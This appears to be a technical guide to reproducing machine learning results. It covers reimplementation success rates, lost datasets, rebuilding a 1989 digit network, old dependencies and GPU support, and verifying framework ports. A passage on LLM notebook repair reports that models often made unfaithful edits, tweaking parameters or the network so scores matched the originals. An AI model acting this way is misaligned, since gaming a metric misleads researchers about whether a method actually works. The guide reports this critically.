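If a paper's code is missing, the only option is to reimplement the method. The best evidence on how often that works is still Raff's *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (2019). Between 2012 and 2017, he tried to implement 255 papers, the oldest from 1984. He left out any paper whose code he had read before succeeding, and any by people he knew well.

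Raff counted a paper as reproduced if his own code confirmed at least 75% of its claims. A speedup only had to be of the same order of magnitude as the published one, so a 300-fold speedup confirmed a claim of 700-fold. For rankings of methods, at least 90% had to match. As a last resort, he accepted a score within 10% of the published one. He reproduced 162 papers, or 63.5%. These criteria are loose for a claim such as a half-point gain on CIFAR-100, so the rate would be lower for such claims.

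Raff then recorded 26 features of each paper and tested which were associated with successful reproduction. Readability, which he defined by how many times he had to read a paper before he had a complete implementation, had the strongest link. He reproduced every paper that took a single reading, but the measure is partly circular, since people reread papers that give them trouble. He succeeded more often with papers that specified their hyperparameters, and with empirical papers than with theoretical ones. He also did well with papers that had detailed pseudocode (an outline of the algorithm in code-like form) or none at all, but less well with those that gave a terse list of steps. He never reproduced a paper that needed a computing cluster.

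Papers with more tables were also reproduced more often, as were papers with fewer equations, with p-values of 0.010 and 0.004. Raff tested 26 features, so a strict correction for multiple tests would require a p-value below about 0.002, and these two links may be chance. The year of publication, the conference, and whether the authors had released code, which Raff had not read, made no visible difference.

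Raff wrote to authors about 50 papers. He reproduced 22 of the 26 papers whose authors replied, and 1 of the 24 whose authors did not. He reproduced 68% of the 205 papers whose authors he did not contact, so he was mostly asking about hard papers. The replies may have supplied missing details, but Raff also suggests that getting a reply made him try harder. Responsive authors may also write clearer papers.

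He did not record why each failure happened. From memory, he listed unclear notation, missing steps, gradients that the paper left the reader to derive, and missing hyperparameters or other small details. Modern frameworks compute gradients automatically, which removes most of the gradient problem but leaves the other three. The study also has only one implementer, who chose many of the papers for a software library he was writing. Some covered well-known algorithms, for which he had lecture notes to help.

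### Counting the time instead of the successes

*Research Reproducibility as a Survival Analysis* (Raff, 2021) studies how long it takes to reproduce a paper, using a method that medical researchers use to study how long patients live. The analysis treats a failed attempt as a paper that Raff had not yet reproduced, because the result can depend on when he stopped trying. His longest successful effort took four and a half years, on and off, and would have counted as a failure if he had stopped after four.

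His reference manager held the start dates, and the GitHub history of his library held the finish dates for 90 of the 162 successes. The median was 53.5 days and the mean 218.8, because a few papers took years. He had no times for the failures, so he assumed that he had spent the mean time on each. Using the median instead gave similar findings. The model is

$$\lambda(t \mid x) = \lambda_0(t)\, e^{x^{\top}\beta}$$

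where $\lambda$ is the rate at which papers still unreproduced on day $t$ get reproduced, $\lambda_0$ is a baseline rate shared by all papers, $x$ holds the features of the paper and $\beta$ their weights. Each feature multiplies the rate by a constant factor.

That factor was 4.46 for papers of excellent readability and 0.27 for the least readable. Raff reads these as reproduction 4.46 times faster and 3.70 times slower, but they compare the daily chance of success, which gives the same ratio for speed only if the baseline rate stays constant. Using a more flexible version of the model, Raff found that reproduction times rose for papers published since 2005, a trend the yes-or-no analysis had missed. The times are calendar days that include jobs, holidays and other papers, so they are a poor measure of hours of work. Given these times, a replicator who gives up after two weeks should probably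 report that the result was not reproduced in two weeks.

### Withdrawn, altered and lost data

Complete code is of little use without its data. *Beyond the Text* (2026), an audit of papers written by AI agents, excluded 79 repositories because a dataset or checkpoint was unavailable, and only 10 because source code was missing.

Some owners withdraw their datasets. In 2020, MIT took down Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million small pictures, because of offensive labels and images. CIFAR-100, a hand-labeled subset of it, is still available. In December 2023, the nonprofit LAION withdrew LAION-5B, a list of more than five billion links to captioned images, after researchers found that some led to suspected child abuse material. It released a cleaned list in 2024. Since the dataset consists of links, two teams that download the images a year apart get different sets even if they use the same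 list.

A dataset can change while keeping its name, which makes the change hard to notice. In 2021 the maintainers of ImageNet, the standard large image collection, produced a version with blurred faces, so a replicator has to check which version they have. Data can also be lost through neglect. The original MNIST test set had 60,000 handwritten digits, but the public one has only 10,000. The other 50,000 were missing until researchers reconstructed them in 2019.

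The raw data may survive without a full record of how it was prepared. Zamparo (2018), in *Failure to reimplement*, tried to rebuild a network that judges the sentiment of tweets, using a public set of 1.6 million. Teams that started from this set had ended up with vocabularies of 364,464, 264,936 and 76,643 words. The smallest vocabulary had the same listed steps as the largest, plus converting everything to lowercase, but that step seems unlikely to remove almost four fifths of the words. At 60 numbers per word, the largest vocabulary needs about 22 million word parameters and the smallest under 5 million. After two weeks, Zamparo had a poor model and could not tell whether the network or the preprocessing was at fault.

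If the paper gives a vocabulary size, a number of examples or a number of parameters, the replicator can adjust the preprocessing until the count matches before training anything. If data files are missing, the best option is to find a copy on another site and check it against the same counts. If there is no copy, the replicator can still test the paper's ranking of two methods by training both on a similar dataset, but can't test the absolute scores.

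### Rebuilding a digit recognizer from 1989

All these problems came up when Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, rebuilt one of the oldest results in deep learning, as he described in his 2022 blog post *Deep Neural Nets*. In 1989, Yann LeCun and colleagues at AT&T Bell Laboratories had trained a network with about 1,000 neurons to read handwritten zip code digits. The original software was written in Lisp and had a French manual. Karpathy wrote a new version in PyTorch from the paper.

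| Detail | What the 1989 paper gives | What Karpathy used |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 7,291 training and 2,007 test digits, 16 by 16 pixels | The same numbers of MNIST digits, chosen at random and shrunk to that size |
| Range of the starting weights | A formula that reads "2 4 / F" in the digital copy | $2.4/\sqrt{F}$, where $F$ is the number of inputs to a neuron |
| Connections between two of the layers | A scheme "that will not be discussed here" | Overlapping blocks |
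| Activation function | tanh, an S-shaped curve | Plain tanh, though he suspected a rescaled version |
| Optimizer | A variant of Newton's method | Plain gradient descent, which the paper suggested was nearly as good |

Karpathy guessed that the garbled formula had lost a decimal point and perhaps a square root. For a neuron with 25 inputs, the range is 0.48 with the square root, five times the 0.096 without it.

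His network misread 4.09% of the test digits, against 5.00% in the paper, and 0.62% of the training digits, against 0.14%. He said he had reproduced the numbers "roughly, but not exactly". The 0.91-point gap on the test digits may be due to chance, since the difference between two such error rates, each measured on about 2,000 images, has a standard error of about 0.66 points. The choice of images alone is unlikely to explain the gap on the training digits, 45 errors against 10, so at least one of the substitutions probably mattered.

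Training took three days on a 1989 workstation and about 90 seconds on Karpathy's laptop. Training every combination of two formulas for the starting weights and three versions of the activation function there, with ten seeds each, would take an hour and a half. The post reports one combination, so readers can't tell from it which guess affected the result.

Karpathy then deliberately modernized the method. He changed the loss and switched to AdamW, which applies some weight decay by default. He also randomly shifted the training images, replaced tanh, trained for longer and added dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. Test error fell to 1.59%. A replicator who filled the gaps in the paper with current practices would therefore have beaten the published result by more than three percentage points, but with a different method.

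Karpathy's largest substitution, MNIST digits for the original images, was probably avoidable. He believed the originals were lost, but a Stanford page still offers zip code digits for download, with exactly 7,291 training and 2,007 test images of 256 pixels each. R Documentation's *zip.train* credits the same files to AT&T's neural network group and LeCun. Because the counts match, these are very likely the 1989 images, though the pixel values may have been processed differently. The Stanford page calls the test set "notoriously 'difficult'" and an error of 2.5% excellent, so Karpathy's 1.59% suggests his MNIST digits were easier to read. Running his original script on the Stanford files would show how much of the mismatch with the 1989 results came from the data.

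## Running old code: restoring the old environment or updating the code

Karpathy had to write his own program from the paper. People replicating more recent work can often download the original code, but it may not start. They can then backport (install old libraries) or modernize (edit the code), and the better choice depends on what broke and which GPUs are available.

### Why old code stops running

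Authors can list the Python packages their code needs in a `requirements.txt` file. An entry such as `numpy==1.16.2` fixes the version, but a bare `numpy` installs the newest one that works with the installed Python. In *Computational Reproducibility*, Blum and Schenkel checked 151,759 GitHub repositories linked to computer science papers and found that only 46.6% contained any file describing the software environment. Of the 82,225 files in the `requirements.txt` style, 42.9% fixed every version, 31.8% fixed some and 18.4% fixed none. Entries for the numerical packages NumPy, SciPy and pandas lacked a version 30% of the time. Only 1.5% of entries for certifi, a list of website security certificates, lacked one, even though certificates expire and the newest list is nearly always the right one.

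Even a complete list leaves out the Python version, because pip, the standard installer, cannot change it. In *Install PyTorch 1.7*, a thread on PyTorch's forum, a user could not install version 1.7 because they had Python 3.11, which came out two years after that version, and there was no package for that combination. The error wrongly suggested that PyTorch 1.7 no longer existed. Switching to Python 3.8 solved the problem. When some other packages have no build for the installed Python, pip tries to compile the old source code, which often fails with compiler errors.

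Add-on packages with their own GPU code must match the installed versions of both PyTorch and CUDA. The computer vision library MMCV, for instance, has prebuilt packages for PyTorch 1.4 only in MMCV versions 1.0.0 to 1.2.1. Installation channels can also close. PyTorch (2025) stopped publishing packages for Conda, an alternative installer, starting with version 2.6. An old Conda environment file that doesn't specify a PyTorch version can therefore get at most PyTorch 2.5.1 from the official channel, and 2.5.1 does not run on the newest GPUs.

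An unpinned package may install but no longer work with the code. *Automated Modernization of Machine Learning Engineering Notebooks for Reproducibility* (Jin, Wang and Nie, 2026) describes a notebook from Kaggle, a machine learning competition site, that trains a classifier with the decision-tree library XGBoost on data whose classes are numbered 1 to 7. Newer versions of XGBoost accept only class numbers that start at 0, so the notebook now stops with an error. Similarly, NumPy 1.24 removed the name `np.float`, which a lot of older code uses.

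Errors like these at least show where the problem is. Changes that alter results without raising an error are worse. In early 2019, PyTorch rounded down when it divided one integer tensor (an array of numbers) by another, so 7 / 2 gave 3. Current versions give 3.5, so code that relied on the rounding can run to the end but produce different results.

Saved weights may also fail to load. Since version 2.6, PyTorch's `torch.load` by default rejects files that contain arbitrary Python objects, because loading such a file can run hidden code. Many old checkpoints contain such objects. The replicator can turn the check off, but this is safe only for files from a trusted source.

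### What a container preserves

A container image stores the research code together with most of the software it depends on. Google Cloud's deep learning images, which are typical, contain Python, a framework, CUDA, cuDNN and many supporting packages. The container uses whatever GPU and driver the host computer has.

| Combination | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Old image, newer driver | Runs, because new drivers accept programs built with older CUDA versions |
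| New image, old driver | Fails if the driver is too old for the CUDA version in the image, which is common on shared clusters where only an administrator can update the driver |
| Old image, newer generation of GPU | Fails or falls back to the CPU, because the old framework has no compiled code for that GPU |

Authors also tend to share instructions for building an image instead of the image itself. Blum and Schenkel found files with such instructions for Docker, the most common container software, in 7.1% of repositories. Running the commands in these files years later downloads the current version of any package whose version the file doesn't specify, and the base image named in the file may no longer be available.

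Companies delete old images on a schedule. Jin and colleagues could not download Kaggle images that were more than two years old. Google Cloud lists an end date for each image, one year after support for it ends. For the image with PyTorch 2.4, released in July 2024, that date was 24 July 2026. A replicator who gets an old environment working should therefore save the finished image to a file with `docker save`, and keep the output of `pip freeze`, which lists every installed version, in case the image is lost.

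### The support window of a GPU

PyTorch's ready-made packages contain machine code for a fixed list of GPU generations. NVIDIA gives each type of GPU a number, the compute capability, such as 7.0 for the V100. A GPU can run code compiled for an earlier type with the same number before the dot, but not code for a lower one. Each GPU therefore works with a window of PyTorch versions, from the first release compiled for it to the last. As of December 2026, with 2.15 the current release, the windows are:

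| Generation | Example | Compute capability | First PyTorch version | Last PyTorch version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volta | V100 | 7.0 | Before 1.0 | 2.14 |
| Turing | T4 | 7.5 | 1.0 | Still supported |
| Ampere | A100, RTX A6000 | 8.0, 8.6 | 1.7 | Still supported |
| Hopper | H100 | 9.0 | 2.0 | Still supported |
| Blackwell | RTX 5090 | 10.0, 12.0 | 2.7 | Still supported |

PyTorch publishes each release in several builds for different CUDA versions, so you can't tell from the version number alone whether a package will work. PyTorch's installation page for old releases lists 2.7.0 with CUDA 11.8, 12.6 and 12.8. Of these, only the 12.8 build works on Blackwell cards, which need a build made with CUDA 12.8 or later, according to a reply in the forum thread *Support for NVIDIA RTX 5090 (CUDA SM_120)*.

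PyTorch can detect a GPU even when the installed build has no code for it. In *RTX 5050 (sm_120) Support Timeline*, the owner of a Blackwell card reports that PyTorch 2.5.1 detected the card and printed a warning, but the program then stopped with the message "no kernel image is available for execution on the device". (A kernel here is a small program that runs on the GPU.) The usual check, `torch.cuda.is_available()`, shows only that PyTorch can see a GPU. `torch.cuda.get_arch_list()` lists the GPU generations that the build has code for, and multiplying two small matrices on the GPU is a good final test.

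Current packages may keep working on new GPUs for longer than old ones did. PyTorch added PTX to the Linux CUDA 13.0 build of version 2.11. PTX is an intermediate code that the driver can translate for GPUs released after the package.

Support for the V100 is ending in stages. Starting with PyTorch 2.11, a plain `pip install torch` fetched a CUDA 13.0 build, as planned in PyTorch's *Transitioning PyPI CUDA wheels to CUDA 13.0 as the stable (Release 2.11)*. That build has no code for the V100, so V100 owners had to request the CUDA 12.6 build by name. Version 2.15 has no CUDA 12.6 build. According to PyTorch, its default is CUDA 13.2, with 13.4 as an alternative.

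V100 owners who compile PyTorch 2.12 or later themselves can use only CUDA 12.6 through 12.9. The source code has needed at least CUDA 12.6 since version 2.12, according to PyTorch's *pypi torch 2.12.0*, and CUDA 12.9 is the last toolkit that can compile for the V100, according to NVIDIA's *Navigating GPU Architecture Support*. The PyTorch project still compiles one CUDA 12.6 build to catch changes that break this option.

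Old programs will run on the V100 for longer. The last driver branch for the card is 580, which NVIDIA will support until mid-2028. Existing programs should keep running on that driver afterwards, but it will no longer get security fixes, and many institutions will not accept an unpatched driver on a shared machine.

### A V100 project on newer hardware

Suppose a team trained a network on a V100 in 2022 with PyTorch 1.12.1. In late 2026, a replicator with a Blackwell card has to update the code for a newer PyTorch version, because no build of 1.12.1 runs on that card. The new score is two points lower than the original. The cause could be a mistake in the edits, a change in PyTorch or cuDNN, or the new GPU, and the replicator can't tell which from the score alone.

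An Ampere GPU, such as a rented A100, makes it possible to separate them because both the old and the new PyTorch run on it. The replicator trains the network three times:

1. the unedited code with PyTorch 1.12.1 on the A100
2. the edited code with PyTorch 2.15 on the A100
3. the edited code with PyTorch 2.15 on the Blackwell card

A gap between runs 1 and 2 comes from the software, including the edits. A gap between runs 2 and 3 comes from the hardware and the code paths that the libraries choose for it. If run 1 is already two points below the published result, the edits did not cause that gap, and the replicator should check the data, the hyperparameters or the published number itself. Each run needs to be repeated with several seeds.

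The choice of build also matters in run 1. PyTorch 1.12.1 came with CUDA 10.2, 11.3 or 11.6, and the 10.2 build fails on an A100 because Ampere GPUs need CUDA 11 or later. The two PyTorch versions need separate Python installations.

A replicator who can still get a V100 can test the effect of the hardware even more cleanly. PyTorch restored support for Volta, the V100's architecture, to its CUDA 12.8 builds in release 2.8 (*CUDA toolkit version and architecture support update*) and removed it again in 2.11 (*pypi torch 2.11.0*). The CUDA 12.8 builds of releases 2.8 to 2.10 therefore run on a V100, an A100 and a Blackwell card, so the replicator can train the network on all three with the same software.

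Ampere cards are too new for the 2019 pooling layer, which was written for PyTorch 1.0. Even PyTorch 1.6 came only in builds for CUDA 9.2, 10.1 and 10.2, according to a copy of its installation page in *如何下载pytorch的历史版本?*, a post on a Huawei Cloud forum. None of those CUDA versions supports Ampere. A Turing card such as the T4 can run both PyTorch 1.0 and 2.15. The T4 is slow by current standards, but that hardly matters for small images.

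### Abandoned frameworks

Old code is hardest to run when its framework has no current version. The main example is TensorFlow 1, the leading framework in the late 2010s. Google released TensorFlow 1.15 in October 2019 and announced that it would be the last major 1.x release. A TensorFlow 1 program first builds a graph of all the computations and then runs it, while TensorFlow 2 by default runs each operation immediately. Updating old code therefore often takes more than renaming a few functions.

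In *RTX A6000 and TensorFlow 1.13.1*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a lab describes buying an RTX A6000, an Ampere card, to train a published network for three-dimensional images. With TensorFlow 1.13.1 and CUDA 10.0, the program did not detect the GPU. With TensorFlow 2.9 and CUDA 11.2, it detected the GPU but failed with other errors that the lab could not fix. The person who replied confirmed that Ampere needs CUDA 11 or later and pointed to the guide for migrating to TensorFlow 2.

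A third option is NVIDIA's own build of TensorFlow 1.15 for newer GPUs. It has the same functions as Google's, and moving code from 1.13 to 1.15 usually takes few edits. The instructions for compiling it use CUDA 12.1 and list compute capabilities 8.0 (Ampere) and 9.0 (Hopper). NVIDIA deprecated the project on 31 July 2025 and made its repository read-only on 12 August. The existing build is still useful on an Ampere or Hopper card, but it has no code for Blackwell.

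On a Blackwell card, the replicator can try the `tf.compat.v1` module in TensorFlow 2, which runs many old graph programs. The module lacks `tf.contrib`, a large collection of experimental functions that research code used heavily. The replicator can also train small networks on the CPU with the original TensorFlow 1.15 and Python 3.7. The remaining option is to port the code to another framework, which requires showing that the translated network computes the same thing.

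Three smaller frameworks have also ended. The University of Montreal stopped developing Theano after version 1.0 in 2017, though a descendant called PyTensor survives for statistical modeling. Preferred Networks, the Japanese company behind Chainer, moved its research to PyTorch in December 2019 and limited Chainer to maintenance. The Apache Software Foundation retired MXNet in 2023, and the last MXNet packages use CUDA 11.2, which supports Ampere GPUs but not Hopper ones. Code for these frameworks runs most easily in an old container on a GPU from the same period, and otherwise needs to be ported to a current framework.

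### Backporting and modernizing in practice

A careful backport starts from the best available record of the original versions, such as a training log or a `requirements.txt` file. If there is none, the commit date indicates only the newest versions the code could have used, because researchers often keep a working installation unchanged for a year.

1. Choose the framework version first, then a Python version and CUDA build that it supports and that the GPU can run.
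2. Install the framework by itself from its own download server.
3. Install the other packages with a cutoff date. The installer uv has an option for this, `--exclude-newer`, which also applies to the packages that those packages need.
4. Check that the GPU works, evaluate the authors' released weights if there are any, and only then train.

Step 3 matters because a list of direct dependencies doesn't set the versions of the packages they depend on. If a file pins an old PyTorch but not NumPy, pip may install a NumPy version that the old PyTorch cannot use.

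Updating old code works best in stages. PyTorch usually prints a warning for several releases before it removes a function, so moving code from 1.0 to 1.13 and then to 2.15 gives warnings with instructions, while a direct jump gives only errors. The release notes have a section on changes that break old code, and reading it for every version in between is the best protection against silent changes. Each edit should be a separate commit. The hyperparameters should stay as they are until the code runs, because changing them along with the code makes a wrong score much harder to explain. If the old version still runs somewhere, the replicator can feed both versions the same weights and batch and compare the outputs.

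### What happened to 12,106 Kaggle notebooks

Jin and colleagues made the largest direct comparison of backporting with the current environment. They collected 51,743 notebooks from 75 Kaggle competitions, dating from September 2016 to May 2025. They kept the 12,106 Python notebooks that had earned a score on Kaggle, had run for at most 600 seconds and used no outside data.

They ran each notebook up to ten times in a recent Kaggle container, with one RTX A6000 GPU, four processor cores and 30 GB of memory. A notebook counted as reproducible if a statistical test found no difference between the new scores and the original one. The test could not work if the new scores were all identical, so in that case the notebook passed if its score was within 10% of the original.

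For backporting, a program chose the Python and package versions based on the notebook's submission date. A notebook submitted on 1 October 2021 got Python 3.9, because Python 3.10 came out three days later. For each package the notebook imported, the program chose the newest version released before the submission. It installed these versions inside the same recent container.

| Outcome | Current environment | After backporting |
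|---|---|---|
| Reproducible, no errors | 1,271 | 972 |
| Reproducible, although some code failed | 1,900 | 515 |
| No errors, but the score differed or was missing | 636 | 879 |
| Errors, not reproducible | 8,002 | 9,151 |
| Failed outright, for example by running out of time | 297 | 589 |
| Share reproducible | 26% | 12% |

In the current environment, 1,907 notebooks ran without errors, and nearly as many, 1,851, did after backporting to older libraries. Among these, the score matched the original in 67% of cases before backporting but only 53% after. Older libraries should bring scores closer to the original, so the backported environments were probably poor copies of the original ones, although the two groups did not contain the same notebooks.

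The restored environments were probably poor copies of the originals. Kaggle's old images did not always contain the newest package versions available on the day of submission. The program also set versions only for packages that a notebook imported by name, so their dependencies could be missing or too new. Most importantly, the study used an Ampere GPU. PyTorch and TensorFlow packages from before late 2020 have no code for Ampere, so the older deep learning notebooks were paired with libraries that could not use the GPU.

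The notebooks also differ from research code. All of them finished within ten minutes on Kaggle, and many competitions use tabular data, for which XGBoost and similar methods are more common than neural networks. Kaggle keeps most of its test sets secret, so the researchers held out part of the public training data for testing. The notebooks therefore trained on less data than before and were tested on different examples. This probably lowered the share that reproduced in both environments, while the lenient criterion for a match raised it, so the 26% is a rough figure.

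The study is good evidence against automatically choosing old software versions by date and running them on whatever GPU is available, but it is weak evidence about running a single repository with its recorded versions on a GPU from the right period.

### Repairing the notebooks with language models

Jin and colleagues then tested modernization with a tool called MLEModernizer. It runs a notebook in the current environment and gives a language model the code, the errors, the running time, the score and the original score. The model returns a new version of the whole notebook, and the cycle repeats until the score is within 10% of the original, up to 16 times. Depending on the problem, the tool prompts the model to fix errors, shorten the running time or, if the code runs but the score is off, bring the score closer to the original.

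Two language models tried to repair 8,210 notebooks that had not reproduced, seeing the result of each repair before trying again. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 made 3,292 of them (40.1%) reproducible, at an average cost of $0.65 per notebook. GPT-OSS-120b, a smaller OpenAI model with public weights, made 3,683 (44.9%) reproducible, for less than one cent each. GPT-5.2 fixed only 16.2% in a single attempt, so seeing the result of each repair more than doubled its success rate. With GPT-5.2's repairs and the notebooks that already worked, 53% of all 12,106 notebooks are reproducible. Both models are about a year old or older, and current ones would probably repair more.

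The most common error at the start was `NameError`, which occurs when code uses an undefined name. One failed import can cause dozens of these further down a notebook. GPT-5.2 reduced the number of `NameError`s from 51,772 to 498. `AttributeError`s, caused by missing or renamed parts of a library, fell less, from 19,923 to 3,265, and made up most of the remaining errors. Notebooks that ran out of time were the hardest to fix. Of 15,718 attempts to shorten the running time, 127 led directly to a reproducible result.

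A repaired notebook that reaches its old score may no longer do the same thing. Two people compared 368 notebooks before and after repair and judged whether the versions were functionally equivalent. They judged 71.5% of GPT-5.2's repairs equivalent and 52.7% of GPT-OSS-120b's. If those shares hold among the notebooks that became reproducible, GPT-5.2 faithfully repaired about 29% of the 8,210 notebooks and GPT-OSS-120b about 24%, even though GPT-OSS-120b made more of them reproducible.

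Nearly half of the unfaithful repairs came from the step that moves the score toward the original, in which the language model may make small changes to parameters or to the network. Such changes may be acceptable to someone who only wants a working notebook, but they defeat the purpose of a replication, because a score obtained by adjusting the code to match the original is no evidence that the original method produces it. A replicator can avoid this by using the model only to repair errors, withholding the published score from it, and reading every edit before the full training run.

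### Choosing a route

A replicator who wants to check a published number should stay as close to the original environment as the available GPUs allow. Updating the code is usually worth the effort for someone who wants to use the method, since the code has to run on current software anyway. Running both the original and updated versions on one GPU that supports both takes more work but shows whether the software changed the result.

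| Route | Best when | Needs | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original environment | The authors' image or exact versions survive | A GPU of the original generation, or one that the old packages support | The old stack may contain bugs that shaped the result |
| Backporting | Versions are known or easy to infer, and the code is long or hard to understand | A GPU inside the old framework's support window | The environment is only an approximate copy, often without any sign of it |
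| Modernization | The framework is still alive and the only GPU is a new one | Release notes for the versions in between, and time to read the code | Silent changes in behavior, or edits that alter the method |
| Port | The framework is dead, or the method has to work inside a project that uses another one | Good knowledge of both frameworks and a reference output from the old code | Different defaults and translation mistakes |

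## Porting a model to another framework and checking the port

Translating a network into another framework is usually quick, but checking that the translation computes the same thing takes longer, because a faulty port often runs without errors and reaches a plausible but lower score. The fastest way to check is to compare the two programs piece by piece before any long training run, since each comparison takes seconds and a mismatch narrows the search to a few lines of code.

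### Where translated models go wrong

In *Challenges and Practices of Deep Learning Model Reengineering*, Jiang, Banna and colleagues (2023) studied 348 defects reported in 27 popular computer vision projects on GitHub. They mostly read the issues with the longest discussions, and sorted the defects by stage of work.

| Stage | Defects | Most common symptom | Most common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
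| Setting up the environment | 157 | Crash (83%) | Changed or misused library functions (46%) |
| Preparing the data | 68 | Crash | Wrong preprocessing (38%) |
| Defining the model | 33 | Crash | Wrong initialization, loading or saving of weights (67%) |
| Training | 90 | Low accuracy (34%) | Many, led by training configuration and hyperparameters |

Training defects are the hardest for a replicator to notice, because 72% of them do not crash the program. In 38 cases the code ran on the original data but did not reach its documented performance, and 26 of those cases were training defects.

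These counts describe reruns better than ports. People who had written their own version of a model reported under 1% of the defects, perhaps because they fix their own mistakes without opening a public issue. The study's interviews are better evidence about ports. Six interviewees had led a student team that rebuilt seven vision models in TensorFlow. The work took two years and cost about $15,000 per model, more than half of it for rented processors. The team struggled to work out what the original code did and to match its accuracy. It also found three cases in which a supposedly standard operation behaved differently across frameworks, and reported them to the framework's owners.

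### The checks in order

*Reproducing Algorithm Implementation*, from the developers of Huawei's MindSpore framework, advises running the original program before translating any of it, because some official code does not reach the accuracy reported in the paper. That run also supplies a loss curve and a set of weights to compare the port against.

Most of the checks need only one batch of data, so an old framework can do its part on the CPU, which avoids the search for a GPU that it supports. The two frameworks don't have to share a computer either. Each program can save its arrays to NumPy files, and a third script can compare them. The order is:

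1. Load identical weights into both networks, after checking that the number and shapes of the weight arrays agree.
2. Feed both networks the same saved batch and compare the output of every layer.
3. Give both loss functions the same outputs and labels, and compare the loss.
4. Compare the gradient for each weight array.
5. Take one optimizer step and compare how much each weight changed.
6. Train both networks briefly on the same batches in the same order and compare the loss curves.

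The order matters because a mistake at one step affects all the later ones. If the outputs of layer 5 differ, the loss and every gradient will differ too.

Frameworks store the same weights in different layouts. Keras, TensorFlow's main interface for building networks, stores the weights of a dense layer as inputs by outputs, while PyTorch stores them as outputs by inputs. For a convolution, Keras uses the order height, width, inputs, outputs, and PyTorch uses outputs, inputs, height, width. Forgetting to transpose an array usually causes a crash, but a square matrix loads without an error and gives wrong results. Keras also puts the color channels of an image last, while PyTorch puts them first. If the network flattens an image into a list of numbers before a dense layer, the numbers come out in a different order, so that layer's weights must be reordered to match.

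PyTorch's `load_state_dict` stops with an error when the names in the checkpoint and the model do not match. People often silence the error with `strict=False`, which leaves any unmatched layer at its random starting values.

*Layer outputs.* Both networks should be in inference mode, which turns off dropout and makes batch normalization use its stored averages. If the final outputs disagree, a binary search finds the layer responsible. It compares the outputs of the middle layer, then those of the middle layer in whichever half contains the first mismatch, and so on. This takes about seven comparisons for a network of 100 layers. PaddleNLP is a language-model library for Baidu's framework PaddlePaddle, and its *Precision Alignment* recommends this search along with PaDiff, a tool that finds the first differing layer automatically.

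TensorFlow's *Validating correctness & numerical equivalence* describes a similar procedure for moving from TensorFlow 1 to 2. It first checks that a second call to the network reuses the existing weights, because old graph code often creates new ones when it runs in TensorFlow 2. It then sets every weight to 0.001 and compares the two versions numerically. This test is weak by itself, because transposing a square constant matrix or swapping it with another of the same shape changes nothing. The last step is stronger because it uses a tool that makes both versions draw the same random numbers, so it also covers random starting weights and dropout.

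*Inputs.* The saved batch should come from the old program, after all its preprocessing. The new preprocessing should be checked separately on a few image files, with random cropping and flipping switched off. The student team in the study by Jiang and colleagues compared processed images by eye because the random steps made numerical comparison difficult. Checking by eye catches a wrong crop or swapped colors but could easily miss a small difference in resizing.

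The loss function can be tested without the network, using random arrays as inputs. A common mistake is to pass probabilities to a function that takes logits, the raw scores a network produces before they are converted to probabilities. PyTorch's `CrossEntropyLoss` takes logits, while the Keras equivalent takes probabilities unless the caller sets `from_logits=True`. Another common mistake is to sum the loss over the batch where the original averaged it, which multiplies the gradient by the batch size.

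The gradient comparison should use training mode with the dropout rate set to zero, because inference mode does not show how batch normalization behaves during training. After the pass, the replicator can also compare the stored averages in each batch-normalization layer to check whether both versions update them at the same rate.

A check of one optimizer step works best when it gives both optimizers the same saved gradients and compares the change in each weight instead of the weight itself. With a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, Adam's first step moves each weight by at most $10^{-5}$, so a check that accepts differences of $10^{-3}$ between the weights would pass even an optimizer that does nothing.

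*论文复现指南-CV方向*, a Chinese guide to reproducing computer vision papers, gives a rule for comparing the first few training losses of the original model and the port. If the losses differ on the first batch, the fault is in the forward pass (the calculation from input to output). If they first differ on the second batch, the replicator should check the hyperparameters and then the gradients. If they agree for two or more batches, the backward pass is probably right.

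Comparing two batches doesn't test the learning-rate schedule or anything else that changes later in training. The student team therefore compared accuracy after 25% of training, because they had noticed that a model often reaches 70% of its final result within the first 10% to 25%. This check still misses errors in a schedule that lowers the learning rate halfway through, but printing both programs' learning rates for every epoch would show them and takes almost no compute.

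### How close the numbers should be

Published tolerances differ by a factor of about a thousand. TensorFlow's procedure allows an absolute difference of $10^{-5}$ plus a millionth of the value. *Compare the hidden-states of the TensorFlow and PyTorch models* (thomwolf, 2019) sets a limit of $10^{-3}$ and gives $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-6}$ as typical. The comparison function in MaxText, Google's JAX code for training language models, has a default tolerance of 0.01.

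Part of the disagreement is about size. A 32-bit number, the usual format, has about seven significant digits. Between 64 and 128 the nearest representable numbers are $7.6 \times 10^{-6}$ apart, so two logits near 111 cannot differ by $10^{-6}$ at all. They are either equal or at least seven times further apart than that. Dividing the largest difference in a layer by the largest value in it avoids the problem. As rules of thumb for 32-bit arithmetic:

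| Comparison | Good | Worth investigating |
|---|---|---|
| Number and shapes of weight arrays | Identical | Any difference |
| Layer outputs, relative to the largest value | Below $10^{-5}$ | Above $10^{-4}$ |
| Loss on one batch | Below $10^{-5}$ | Above $10^{-4}$ |
| Gradients, relative to the largest value in the array | Below $10^{-4}$ | Above $10^{-3}$ |
| Weight changes from the same saved gradients, relative | Below $10^{-4}$ | Above $10^{-3}$ |
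| Short training run | Curves within the run-to-run variance | A gap that persists over several seeds |

A correct port of a deep network can exceed these figures because rounding differences build up from layer to layer. For language models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, PaddleNLP lists accepted differences of $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-3}$ in the layers and $10^{-5}$ in the loss. The largest and smallest of the four models have the same layer tolerance, which is stricter than that of the two in between, so size alone doesn't determine the right figure.

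If it is unclear whether a difference comes from rounding or from a mistake in the port, running both versions in 64-bit arithmetic usually shows which. A rounding difference shrinks by many orders of magnitude, but one caused by a wrong constant or a misplaced layer does not.

A typo can also make a tolerance too loose. One of PaddleNLP's example scripts sets the comparison tool's relative tolerance to `1e3`, or 1,000, presumably instead of `1e-3`. Under the usual formula, that would accept almost any output. Breaking one layer on purpose can reveal such a mistake, because the check should then fail.

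A port can be usable even if a hidden layer's output differs noticeably from the original. Hugging Face ran an automatic conversion from PyTorch to TensorFlow in which the final outputs differed by only $4.5 \times 10^{-6}$ but a hidden layer differed by 0.06. A developer raised the permitted error to 0.1 and accepted the port. That is reasonable if the model will only be used for inference. Someone who plans to train the converted model should first find out what causes the 0.06 difference, since gradients pass through the hidden layers.

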